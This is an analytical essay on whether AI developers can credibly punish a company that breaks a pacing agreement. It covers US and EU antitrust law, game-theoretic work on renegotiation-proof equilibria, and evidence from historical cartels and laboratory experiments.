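The waiver Amodei asked for would have been modest. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, in which AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" reflects the administration's suspicion that the leading companies want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for stricter safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

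Critics of corporate power also distrust the request for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A broad exemption would be open to abuse, since companies allowed to agree to develop more slowly can also save money on research and protect their existing products. But a developer that fears a race could reasonably and sincerely want both regulation and permission to coordinate until it arrives. *Buist* also shows that the legal risk is real.

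Many antitrust specialists think existing law leaves AI developers enough room to coordinate on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller argues this in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, pointing to existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* in doubting that agencies could lawfully weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

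Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would reassure developers about the government but would not stop customers or an excluded rival from suing. Congress has also reduced the legal risks of joint research. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance generally owe only single damages instead of triple. These protections help with shared safety research but do not cover a general limit on what each company may research by itself.

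Some legislators want to go further. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reported that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill in July with a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported another attempt in September.

An antitrust exemption that covered only conversations or threat information would do little to help developers punish a defector. When Congress exempted the sharing of cybersecurity information in 2015, it stated that the law did not permit boycotts. A similar AI law would let developers warn each other about a dangerous model, but would not let them agree to cut off the company that built it. Being allowed to talk might even weaken deterrence, by making it easier for developers to negotiate forgiveness for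 a defector.

To punish together safely, developers would probably need a government to approve and supervise the arrangement. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defense. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, but an administration that regards the companies' request as "moat-digging" is unlikely to use it for pacing. Supervision would also bring duties. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members, without explanation, to disconnect their private telephone lines to an outside broker. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's role under securities law could not excuse this, because it had given him no notice or hearing. An AI body with similar powers would have to hear a suspected defector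 before cutting it off, which may take longer than a short response window allows.

### The European Union

EU law is at least as strict about the underlying agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit "technical development" if this restricts competition. It exempts agreements that improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that safer AI meets these conditions, but they would have to prove it. Fines for violations can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

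In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. The case concerned only technical development, not price fixing. The Commission might view an AI restraint agreement more favorably, because AI developers would be holding back a technology that might cause harm, whereas the carmakers held back one that would have reduced it. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. A developer facing punishment under a secret pact could likewise report the others first.

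## Why forgiving a defector undermines each threat

Developers that can talk to each other can cancel a punishment as easily as they can plan one. The threat to race forever failed the last of the three tests because both firms in the example preferred to cancel it and start over, so a defector had little to fear.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) illustrates the effect with a game of only two rounds. In each round, two players can reach a good outcome worth 4 to each, a middling one worth 3 or a bad one worth 1. The middling and bad outcomes are both equilibria, but a player who cheats on the good one gets 5. The players therefore agree to aim for the good outcome in the first round, then choose the middling one in the second if both complied or the bad one if either cheated. Cheating gains a player 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second, so patient players comply.

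If the players can talk again between the rounds, they will agree on the middling outcome even after one has cheated, because both still prefer 3 to 1. Cheating then goes unpunished, so the good outcome is no longer possible in the first round. Each player ends up with 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 4 + 3 = 7 because they cannot commit to carrying out the punishment.

### What makes a punishment renegotiation-proof

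An agreement specifies what firms should do after every possible history, so it contains many plans for the future, such as one for when everybody has complied and another for after A has cheated. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it contains no plan that both firms strictly prefer to another of its plans. Otherwise, the firms would switch to the better plan whenever the worse one was due.

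In the two-firm example, grim trigger fails the test because both firms prefer its plan of restraint (a payoff of 4 per period) to its plan of endless racing (1 per period). An agreement to race from the first day passes because it contains only one plan, so the firms have no better plan within it to switch to.

The definition is called weak because it allows this odd result. It compares plans only within one agreement, but firms might also consider a different agreement. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a *strongly renegotiation-proof* equilibrium, in which no plan is worse for both firms than a plan from another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Racing from the first day fails this test if the firms are patient, but some games have no equilibrium that passes it.

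Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently arrived at the weak definition, which they called internal consistency, but they used a more lenient test to compare agreements. An agreement can pass their test even if firms would sometimes prefer to switch to another one, provided that under the other agreement they would at some point want to switch back, directly or through a chain of further agreements. At least one agreement always passes this test.

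In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, Pearce allowed a single agreement to include a plan that both firms dislike. He argued that what firms expect after a breach, and which statements they believe, must depend on what has happened. In his theory, firms reject a plan only if some other self-enforcing agreement would leave both better off even at its worst point. A short race that both would rather skip can therefore be credible if the firms know that every workable agreement needs something equally unpleasant.

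### A punishment that benefits the punisher

Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 gives a simple condition for two firms. Suppose an agreement pays each firm more than its rival could hold it down to by force. Sufficiently patient firms can make the agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if, for each possible defector, there is a pair of actions with two properties:

- the most the defector can get, given what the punisher does, is less than the defector's payoff from cooperation;
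- the punisher gets at least as much as it would from cooperation.

The first property makes the punishment hurt even if the defector resists, and the second gives the punisher no reason to call it off. The condition is also very nearly necessary. If no such pair exists even when the defector is allowed exactly its cooperative payoff, no amount of patience helps. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) corrects a mistaken step in the proof and confirms that the condition is sufficient.

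In the two-firm example, each firm gets 4 from cooperating. If A has defected and both firms race, A can get at most 1, so the punishment leaves A worse off. But B also gets 1, which is less than 4, so the second property fails.

Now suppose A holds back for a round while B races. A gets 0 and could get only 1 by resisting. B gets 6, so it prefers this round to ordinary cooperation. This punishment has both properties. Economists call it *penance* because the defector has to accept a loss before cooperation resumes.

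One round of penance deters A if the gain from defecting today is no larger than the discounted loss tomorrow. A gains 6 − 4 = 2 and loses 4 − 0 = 4 one period later, so deterrence requires

2 ≤ 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

Permanent racing has a lower threshold, 0.4, because A loses 3 in every later period instead of 4 once.

A must also be willing to accept the penance. If it races instead, it gets 1 rather than 0 this period, but the penance starts again, so it gets 0 rather than 4 in the next. Accepting is at least as good as racing if 1 ≤ 4δ, so any firm patient enough to be deterred is also patient enough to accept. If A then proposes to skip the penance, B refuses because it would get 4 instead of 6 this period.

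Permanent racing fails even Pearce's more lenient test here. At a discount factor of 0.5 or more, each firm's future under the penance agreement is always worth at least 2 per period on average, while permanent racing is worth 1.

The threshold is higher, at 0.5, because penance lasts exactly one round. Two rounds would not help, because a firm with a discount factor below 0.5 would refuse to start them. If a public coin toss after each round decides whether another follows, however, penance can work below 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.4, it is then worth 1.67 to the defector, the same as permanent racing, while the punisher gets 9.17 instead of the 6.67 from forgiving. Penance thus deters over the same range of discount factors as grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin note that this holds for the prisoner's dilemma in general, though not for most other games. In *Renegotiation-proof equilibria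 in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, van Damme (1989) proved that cooperation between patient players can survive renegotiation, using punishments from which the punisher profits. Farrell had conjectured that only permanent defection would survive.

Other games are less favorable. If two firms without production costs choose how much to sell, and the price falls steadily with total output, they can protect a division of the monopoly profit only if each gets more than one ninth of it. If they compete on price, each needs almost a third. A firm that gets very little from a deal has little to lose, and its partner cannot easily push its profit even lower while still earning its own large share. A restraint agreement that leaves a lagging developer with almost nothing may be hard to enforce for the same reason.

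Penance also becomes less reliable if firms can pay each other, because A's punishment then depends on how well B negotiates. A round of penance yields 6 in total (0 for A and 6 for B) and a round of restraint yields 8, so both firms would gain if A paid B between 2 and 4 to skip penance. If B bargains hard and gets nearly 4, A is almost as badly off as it would be doing penance. If B settles for 3, the threat deters only firms with a discount factor above 2/3, and if B settles for 2, it deters no firm that discounts the future at all.

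### Calling off a race

Fudenberg and Koh do not analyze renegotiation, but their payoffs show whether the firms would want it. In the example used earlier, firms need the threat of a race only at hazards between 0.5 and 1.0, where pacing is worth more to both than racing. At a hazard of 0.9, each would gain 16 percent by calling off the race. They would gain nothing only at the lower boundary, where pacing and racing are worth the same and the threat has nothing to protect. Permanent racing therefore fails the renegotiation test at every hazard where the threat would be useful.

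The firms could not put off their reconciliation for long. Racing carries them above the safety threshold, and to be safe again they have to pause until the threshold catches up. During the pause their profits stop growing and the danger remains. If one unit of time is a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that, at a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather pause than keep racing only during roughly the first six weeks of a race between equals. A punisher that refused to forgive for six weeks would then be in a race that neither side wanted to end, which would deter a defector but be terrible for everyone else.

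Forgiving a defector does no harm if its rival sees the breach immediately, because the rival can race until it catches up and then both can pause, so the defector gains nothing.

The problem is much worse when the breach stays hidden for a while, because the defector then negotiates with a lead. Suppose that rivals see a new model six months after its developer has built it. By the time they discover a breach, the defector has had six months of faster progress. With the same numbers, permanent racing would deter cheating, since cheating would be worth 0.395. The table compares three ways to continue after the discovery. In the last, the firm that kept its word agrees to pause for about ten weeks while the defector advances at the agreed pace, and then both firms advance at that pace.

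| What happens after the discovery | Value to the defector | Value to the firm that kept its word |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.395 | 0.269 |
| Both return to the old terms | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| The firm that kept its word pauses first | 0.433 | 0.342 |

The defector gains only about 1 percent by returning to the old terms, while its rival gains 49 percent, so the defector can hold out for something better. Its rival would still accept the last deal, because 0.342 is more than the 0.269 it would get from a race. The defector would end up 8 percent better off than if it had never cheated. These values are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's model, which leaves out the bargaining that the actual terms would depend on. But they suggest that forgiveness can make a breach profitable when grim trigger would have deterred it.

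### Readmission, silence and dropped campaigns

Excluding a defector from shared safety work usually fails the test too, because sharing benefits both sides. Suppose 0.5 of the 4 units each firm gets from restraint comes from exchanging warnings and test results. If the defector returns to restraint but stays excluded, each firm gets 3.5, so both gain by resuming the exchange. In a larger group, each remaining member also loses a partner, so all of them gain by readmitting the defector.

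In the earlier example, withholding commercially useful help was a credible threat that left the pacing firm with 0.270 and the defector with 0.357. But if the defector offers to start pacing again in return for full cooperation, both firms can get 0.400, so both accept. A punishment can therefore be credible when the punisher acts alone, yet be abandoned once the defector offers to start over. To remain in force after such an offer, exclusion would have to continue even after the defector resumed its restraint, with the defector still supplying warnings but receiving none.

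An exclusion also survives renegotiation if the punishers cannot reverse it. If a cloud provider has given another customer a three-year lease on the chips the defector was renting, it cannot easily return them, even if both companies want to reconcile. This works only if the provider signs the new lease before the defector comes to negotiate.

A published accusation is irreversible, so a defector must make a deal with the accuser before publication. Suppose that exposure would reduce the defector's profits by 3 and bring the accuser customers worth 1. Any payment between 1 and 3 for silence makes both better off, and so does a renewed agreement that is worth more than 1 to the accuser. The threat then fails even though the accuser would profit from carrying it out. An evaluator with a duty to publish could not make this deal.

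Forgiveness can undermine the threat to call for regulation more easily before the law is in force than after. In the earlier example, each firm got 3.5 per period under a law that forced both to hold back, and 4 under voluntary restraint. So while legislators are still debating the bill, both firms would gain if the defector returned to the agreement and its rival dropped the campaign. Once the law is in force, the firms cannot repeal it themselves, although they may lawfully lobby together to weaken it.

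Evidence held by an attorney general is even harder to take back. The state can settle, but for its own reasons, and a state that wants to look firm has less reason to be lenient than a competitor that wants the race to stop. Both forms of regulation are therefore most likely to survive renegotiation once a rival has given up control, so a defector will try to strike a deal before then.

### Reasons not to forgive

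Firms that forgive a breach may not be able to trust each other again, though the argument so far assumes they can. If A has cheated once and B has forgiven it, B has reason to expect A to cheat again.

However, B may find forgiveness worthwhile even if it trusts A very little. Take a discount factor of 0.5, and suppose B thinks that a new agreement will hold for good with probability q. Otherwise A will cheat immediately, B will get 0 for one period, and both will race from then on, which is worth 1 to B today. Refusing the offer means racing now, worth 2. B should accept if

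8q + 1 × (1 − q) ≥ 2,

which means that q must be at least 1/7. B should forgive A even if it thinks there is an 80 percent chance of being cheated again. Lost trust protects the agreement only if the loss is nearly total, or if B also has to think of others. A developer with several partners may refuse to forgive one of them because the rest are watching.

Farrell and Maskin describe a different reason, which comes from work by the economist Geir Asheim. It assumes that any firm can insist at any time on returning to the original rules. Suppose B agrees to overlook A's breach and goes back to restraint. A could then race for another round and afterwards invoke the original rules, which required B to punish A rather than restrain itself. Since neither firm did what the rules required, the rules provide no penalty for this second betrayal. B foresees this and refuses to forgive. This reasoning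 holds only if the original agreement keeps its authority after the parties have agreed to ignore it, which is more plausible for a long-standing custom than for a pact that AI companies signed a few months earlier.

New talks can also fail. Companies may disagree about who cheated, or the people who negotiated the first deal may have left. Suppose the firms have one chance to restart their agreement, which succeeds with probability s, and will race forever if it fails. With a discount factor of 0.5, a defector can expect

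6 + 0.5 × [8s + 2(1 − s)] = 7 + 3s,

compared with 8 for complying. The threat deters only if the talks would fail at least two times in three. With a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 40 and defecting 15 + 27s, so a 7 percent chance of failure is enough. Patient firms have much more to lose from a permanent breakdown, so even a small risk of one can keep them honest.

The risk that talks will fail is a weaker deterrent if the firms can try again. If they hold new talks in every period until the talks succeed, each attempt must have at least a 44 percent chance of failing to deter a defector with a discount factor of 0.9. AI developers have many chances to talk, and they would have strong reasons to keep trying during a dangerous race.

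The economist Barbara McCutcheon argued in 1997 that the law can help a cartel by making meetings expensive. Firms will accept that expense to set up a profitable agreement, but they may not accept it again just to cancel a short punishment. Suppose the discount factor is 0.7 and the firms punish a breach with one period of racing. The punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, slightly more than the 2 it gains from the breach, so it deters if the firms carry it out. An agreement that replaces endless racing with restraint is worth 3 / 0.3 = 10 to each firm, while canceling the punishment is worth only 3. If every meeting brings an expected fine of 5, the firms will meet to make the agreement but not to forgive a breach.

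This works only if the punishment is short. If the firms had threatened to race forever, forgiveness would also be worth 10, and any fine large enough to prevent forgiveness would have prevented the original agreement. In the laboratory, *Do Antitrust Laws Facilitate Collusion?* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) found that costly communication made collusion more stable, though the results did not support McCutcheon's explanation. Another laboratory study, *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), found that a chance to renegotiate helped firms to collude.

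McCutcheon's argument supports the concern that an antitrust exemption covering only conversations would make it easier to forgive a defector, but it is a weak reason to prefer the present legal risk. Developers already meet to discuss safety, so they could raise a breach at a meeting they would hold anyway. They also need to talk to find out whether a suspected breach happened. And a legal risk large enough to stop them from forgiving a defector might stop a cautious company from joining the agreement.

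### Why larger groups find it harder to punish

Penance works well between two firms because the punisher has the advantage to itself. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) examines what happens when more parties have to carry out the punishment, as in environmental treaties, where each country benefits from every other country's efforts.

In his model, N identical countries each choose whether to cooperate. If z of them do, each cooperator gets −c + dz and each free rider gets bz, where c is the cost of cooperating, and d and b are what a cooperator and a free rider gain from each country that cooperates. He assumes values for which each country does best by free riding, although all are better off if all cooperate.

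The countries use a strategy called *Getting Even*, which extends penance to a group. After one country has cheated, it must cooperate alone for a period while the others do not. Each punisher then benefits from a single cooperator and gets b. If the punishers forgive the cheat, everyone cooperates and each gets −c + dN. They prefer to punish only if b is at least as large, so full cooperation can survive renegotiation only if

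N ≤ (b + c) / d.

If b = d = 3 and c = 4, then with two countries the punisher gets 3 from penance and 2 from forgiving, so it punishes. With three countries, each of the two punishers still gets 3 from penance but gets −4 + 9 = 5 from forgiving. Both would rather forgive, so the threat fails. Barrett proves that no other strategy does better under his assumptions.

The limit varies with the problem. With b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10, four countries can sustain full cooperation. With b = d = 1 and c = 149, the limit is 150, but those 150 countries each gain only 1 compared with no cooperation. With the payoffs from the first example, 150 cooperating countries would gain 446 each, but no more than two could sustain an agreement. Large groups can punish cheats only when cooperation is worth little, because otherwise the punishers give up too much.

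A stronger sense of duty would not solve the problem. Barrett also considers countries that always keep the agreements they sign but are free not to sign. With b = d = 3 and c = 4, only two countries out of five join. Each member gets 2, while each of the three outsiders gets 6. Another country would be worse off if it joined, and the members have no credible way to force it to. Developers that honor every commitment could also end up with an agreement that the most important companies never sign.

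Penance may be even harder for a group of AI developers than for Barrett's countries. In an agreement between two firms, the punisher advances alone and gets 6, but in an agreement among five, four punishers advance at once. They compete with one another and create much of the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent, so each probably gets closer to 1, the payoff from a full race, than to 6. The loyal developers would soon want to stop punishing, and the defector would only have to wait until they did.

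Larger groups also give a defector more members to bargain with. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions were suitable for more than two players, because a few members can renegotiate without the rest. If a defector is shut out of shared safety work, one member that forgives it may be enough to undermine the punishment.

Barrett's limit does not give a precise count of how many developers an agreement can hold. In *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, Helland and Hovi (2004) list his restrictive assumptions, including that all countries are identical and that countries can punish only by ceasing to cooperate themselves. Their laboratory test gave his predictions very little support. Developers, by contrast, can aim some punishments at a single company, which spares the punishers much of the loss.

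Barrett found the assumption of joint forgiveness less convincing for firms whose cooperation is illegal, since they may be unable to negotiate openly. AI developers are somewhere between such firms and governments. Their chief executives discuss pacing in public, but their lawyers may not let them discuss how to respond to a company that has broken an agreement.

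## How cartels and experimental firms have punished cheating

Few cartels would last if firms forgave cheating whenever it suited them, because members can talk in secret and no court enforces their agreements. An article from the American Economic Association explains that standard models of cartels avoid this problem by assuming a punishment so severe that nobody cheats, so firms never have to carry it out. Real cartel members have cheated often, and their partners have responded in very different ways.

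### Price wars among the railways

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated openly in the 1880s, before the Sherman Act. The members agreed on each railway's share of the traffic, and the committee published weekly figures on what each had carried. But a railway could still secretly offer shippers a discount, and a rival that lost traffic could not easily tell whether another member had cheated or the loss was due to chance.

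The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how a cartel can survive when its members can't tell whether cheating or low demand caused a bad result. The members treat any unusually bad result as a breach, compete for a fixed time, and then return to the agreement. In their model nobody cheats, because the threat of a price war deters it. Price wars still break out when demand falls, and the firms must fight them even though they know that everyone has probably complied, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame bad luck.

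In the two-firm example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and signs of a breach appear in 70 percent of the periods in which a firm cheats and in 10 percent of the periods in which both comply. Racing for one period after each sign of a breach is not enough to deter cheating. Racing for two periods is enough, but false alarms then reduce the value of the agreement to each firm from 40 to 35.6, or by 11 percent.

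In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) looked for price wars in the railways' weekly prices and shipments from 1880 to 1886. He found that changes in demand and costs could not explain the price movements by themselves. The railways had switched between cooperating and competing, with the main wars in 1881, 1884 and 1885. He estimated that prices were about two-thirds higher when the railways cooperated.

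The cause of the wars is less certain. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared Green and Porter's theory with a rival one, in which firms are most tempted to cheat when demand is high, and found some support for Green and Porter's. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added data on commodity markets and on the prices of other ways to transport grain. They concluded that unexpected shocks in the commodity markets, not regular cycles in demand, triggered the unstable periods. At least some of the wars were therefore probably caused by bad luck rather than cheating.

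### How sugar refiners handled accusations

The most detailed record of discipline inside a cartel comes from the Sugar Institute, a trade association that fourteen US companies founded in December 1927. Together they had nearly all the country's cane sugar refining capacity. Louis Placé, an executive at a medium-sized Philadelphia refinery, wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on the institute's meetings between January 1929 and the middle of 1930. In 2001 the economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin used these notes to reconstruct how the refiners dealt with cheating.

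Sugar refiners already matched each other's public price cuts, often within minutes and before customers had time to buy, so a refiner could win business only with secret discounts. The Institute therefore banned almost every practice that could hide a discount, such as cheap storage or extra time to pay, rather than setting prices directly. After it began work, the gap between the price of refined sugar and the cost of the raw sugar in it grew by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, which more than doubled the refiners' profit margin as a share of the price.

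A refiner that suspected a rival usually brought the charge to a meeting before doing anything else. In March 1929 one refiner, American, accused another, Federal, of giving a hidden discount by loading customers' barges without charge. Both companies sold sugar "free on board" but turned out to disagree about whether the phrase included loading. In another case, an Institute investigator produced an invoice as proof that the refiner Godchaux was selling to a forbidden broker. Placé examined it and decided it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping, and the Institute told the members there had been an error.

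If the accusation was true, the refiner typically confessed, made an excuse or blamed its broker. It then stopped cheating, and the others took no further action. If a refiner kept cheating or openly broke a rule, the others usually copied that violation but kept to the other rules. For example, when one company reduced its charge for rail freight to the lower rate for barges, its rivals did the same.

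The refiners also expected a member to give notice before breaking a rule, even in retaliation. In November 1929 Godchaux objected to the way a competitor, Colonial, was storing sugar, so it refused to let the Institute audit Godchaux's stocks. The other refiners condemned Godchaux because they thought a company should meet such competition openly. Without notice, a third refiner might have mistaken the retaliation for a new breach and retaliated in turn.

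Threats to abandon the whole agreement came only in the South, where several refiners were breaking many rules at once. One large western refiner threatened to ask for the entire code to be suspended in Texas so that everyone could "fight fire with fire".

Genesove and Mullin give a practical reason for this restraint. The refiners sold through brokers who earned a commission on every sale. Some brokers offered secret discounts for their own benefit, so a violation did not prove that the refiner had intended it. A refiner also could not easily get its brokers to follow strict rules one day, ignore them the next and then follow them again.

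The notes offer little support for the fear that firms will negotiate their way out of punishments. The refiners met every week, which McCutcheon's theory implies should have made punishments too easy to cancel, but Genesove and Mullin found no case in which a refiner withdrew a threat or a cheat bargained its way out of a penalty. However, most penalties were so mild that there was little to bargain over, and the notes cover only eighteen months from one company's point of view.

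### Flooding the market or paying compensation

Saudi Arabia responded much more harshly in 1985. It belonged to OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries that had agreed on production quotas, and many members were exceeding theirs. Saudi Arabia had supported the price by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. It then roughly doubled its output within months. The price of US crude oil fell from about $31 a barrel in November 1985 to less than $13 in March 1986.

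The price collapse hurt the countries that had cheated, but also those that had kept to their quotas and producers outside OPEC that had never accepted any. Saudi Arabia was selling about twice as much oil for less than half the price, so it earned no more than before. In December 1986 OPEC's members agreed on new quotas and a target price of $18 a barrel, and some soon exceeded these quotas too. Saudi Arabia also wanted to win back market share, so punishing the cheats was only part of its purpose. The episode shows that a large producer may carry out a very expensive threat, but may tolerate cheating for years first.

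Some cartels have used payments instead. Archer Daniels Midland and four European companies ran a cartel in citric acid, a food ingredient, from 1991 to 1995. They set a sales quota for each company and exchanged sales figures. A company that sold more than its quota in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from members that had sold less than theirs.

Suppose a company exceeded its quota by 1,000 tons and made a profit of $500 on each. If it must then buy 1,000 tons from a rival at the cartel's price instead of producing them itself, it gives up the same $500 a ton, and the rival earns it. Requiring this purchase returns the cheat's gain to the companies that lost it, without a price war. But it adds no penalty, so a company that can sometimes hide its extra sales still expects to profit from cheating. The requirement also works only if the cheat would rather pay than see the cartel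 collapse.

### What ends cartels

In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed studies from many industries and found that cartels only occasionally broke up over cheating or poor monitoring. They had more trouble with new competitors and with adjusting their agreements when conditions changed. The cartels in these studies lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed quickly and others survived far longer.

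The Sugar Institute had the first of these problems, because its members' threats against each other could not restrain companies that had never joined. Before the Institute, foreign refiners, mostly in Cuba, supplied less than half a percent of the refined sugar Americans used. Their share rose to 6 percent in the Institute's first year and almost 15 percent by 1933.

Firms have also used many price wars to bargain over a new agreement. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* studied the American bromine industry's records from 1885 to 1914 and found wars of both kinds. Those that arose because firms could not monitor each other well were short and mild, while the severe ones were attempts to force a new division of the profits. A leading AI developer might similarly use a rival's minor breach as an excuse to demand better terms.

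*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) analyzed international cartels that US or European authorities had caught. Cartels that had planned how to compensate members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to collapse without the authorities intervening. Retaliation may not have caused these collapses, since a cartel that needs to punish someone is already in trouble, but the finding suggests that punishment often fails to restore discipline.

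The evidence on patience is mixed. In the same study, a cartel's survival depended on how heavily its own members discounted the future, but market interest rates made no measurable difference. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* examined more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that they were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. Both results fit the theory that impatient firms are harder to deter, but they differ on whether market interest rates affect firms' patience.

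All these studies have a survivorship problem, because economists mostly know about cartels that somebody caught. Suppose that 60 of 100 cartels collapse within a year and the other 40 last ten years. If the authorities catch 5 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, they will find 3 short cartels and 20 long ones. A researcher would then think 87 percent of cartels last a decade, when the true figure is 40 percent.

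The bias can also run the other way, because a punished member may go to the authorities in revenge, which would make cartels that punish easier to find. A cartel whose members never quarrel may never be discovered. The railways and the sugar refiners worked in the open, so this detection bias does not apply to them, but they are famous partly because they left unusually good records.

### Experiments with talk and forgiveness

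Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sees every agreement, including those that fail immediately. Cooper and Kühn had 346 students at Case Western Reserve University play a two-period pricing game in pairs. In each period, both players chose a low, medium or high price.

In the first period, each player earned 60 points if both chose a high price, but a player who chose medium while the other chose high earned 114. In the second period, each player earned 120 if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low. In each of these three cases, neither player could gain by changing price alone, so the players could use the second period to reward or punish choices made in the first.

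| First period | Second period | Player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a deal to charge the high price | Both choose high | 180 |
| Cheats by choosing medium | Both choose low | 144 |
| Cheats by choosing medium | Both choose medium | 204 |
| Cheats by choosing medium | Both choose high | 234 |

Only the low price is a severe enough punishment to deter cheating. In theory, players who can talk again before the second period will agree to skip the punishment, so no deal will hold in the first period, as in Ray's two-round game.

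Each student played up to 20 rounds and changed partners after each one. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4 percent chose the high price in the first period. From then on, the rules differed between five groups:

- no communication;
- a fixed-form message proposing prices for the first period;
- a fixed-form message that could also say what should happen in the second period after a breach;
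- free chat before the first period;
- free chat before both periods, which made renegotiation possible.

The fixed messages helped only briefly. Even in the group that could send threats, the share choosing the high price had fallen to 12 percent by the last round. With free chat before the game, 72 percent chose the high price at the end. The group that could also renegotiate colluded the most, and its cooperation never declined.

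The threats in the fixed messages failed because they were too mild. In nine out of ten, the proposed punishment was the medium price, which left a cheater with 204 points instead of 180. In the group with a single chat, every explicit threat was to choose the low price, and receiving one reduced a player's probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. An agreement whose penalties are too small may therefore deter cheating no better than one with no penalties.

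The players forgave each other, as the theory predicts. Among players whose partner had broken a deal, 45 percent still chose the high price in the second period if they could not talk again, and 65 percent did so if they could. By rounds 15 and 16, players in the renegotiation group could expect to gain 35 points by cheating, but most of them still kept their word.

Cooper and Kühn think this was because the second chat let victims rebuke cheats, which 73 percent of them did. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". The 56 players in this group who never received a rebuke broke only 2 percent of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49 percent and did not behave better after being rebuked, which is good evidence that rebukes did not reform them. The gap between the 56 and the 20 is only weak evidence that fear of a rebuke kept the majority honest, because players mostly received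 rebukes for cheating.

Shame probably deters cheating much less when the stakes are high. A player could gain 35 points by cheating, worth 27 cents, and an angry message may well outweigh that, but an AI company could gain billions of dollars. Cooper and Kühn also caution that managers may not think it wrong to break a promise to a competitor, and may care more about their colleagues than about a rival's anger.

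Andersson and Wengström had pairs of participants set prices repeatedly and exchange messages that were free, cheap or expensive, depending on the group. When messages cost money, participants sent fewer but charged significantly higher prices. Free messages did not eliminate collusion, though, since prices in that group were still above the competitive level (Fonseca and Normann 2012).

McCutcheon's theory predicts these higher prices, but *Communication in Games and Decision Making under Risk* (Wengström, 2007), a thesis that includes this experiment, shows that the theory is fragile. If firms can change prices only in steps, such as whole cents, renegotiation no longer rules out any outcome that matters. Prices may instead have been higher because people take a message more seriously if the sender paid for it.

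*Credible Communication and Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2012) reports a more direct test of renegotiation, using a two-stage game in which players could punish first-stage cheating in the second stage. Messages before the game increased cooperation in the first stage, but this effect was significantly smaller when players knew they could talk again between the stages, as the theory predicts.

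The two sets of experiments differ mainly in what players could say. Andersson and Wengström allowed only a narrow set of messages, so a victim could propose forgiveness but could not express anger. When Cooper and Kühn added renegotiation to their own fixed-message game, it made little difference. The chance to renegotiate made punishments milder where players could chat freely, but it reduced cooperation only in some experiments.

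### What carries over to AI developers

The sugar refiners' hearings are the most useful model for AI developers, who will also have to interpret ambiguous promises and incomplete evidence. Developers would be less likely to start a race over a misunderstanding if an investigator could examine suspected breaches, the accused company could respond, and companies had to announce any retaliation. The refiners had time to investigate before retaliating because one secret discount did them little harm. Developers have less time if a breach could give a company a decisive lead.

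The railways could return to their agreement after each price war and restore their profits, but a developer that gained a technical lead by cheating would keep it after the punishment ended. If other developers copied the violation, as the refiners did, they would stop the cheat from getting further ahead but would not remove its existing lead. Compensation has the same limit, because a company can hand over its extra revenue from a breach more easily than it can give up what its researchers have learned.

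Price wars also benefit people outside the cartel. Farmers and grain merchants paid less for freight during the railways' price wars, and drivers paid less for fuel after the Saudi decision. But an AI race could endanger everyone, so developers should be much more reluctant than the railways to punish on suspicion. In the example with false alarms, the two firms would spend one period in six racing even if neither ever cheated.

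## Punishments designed to survive renegotiation

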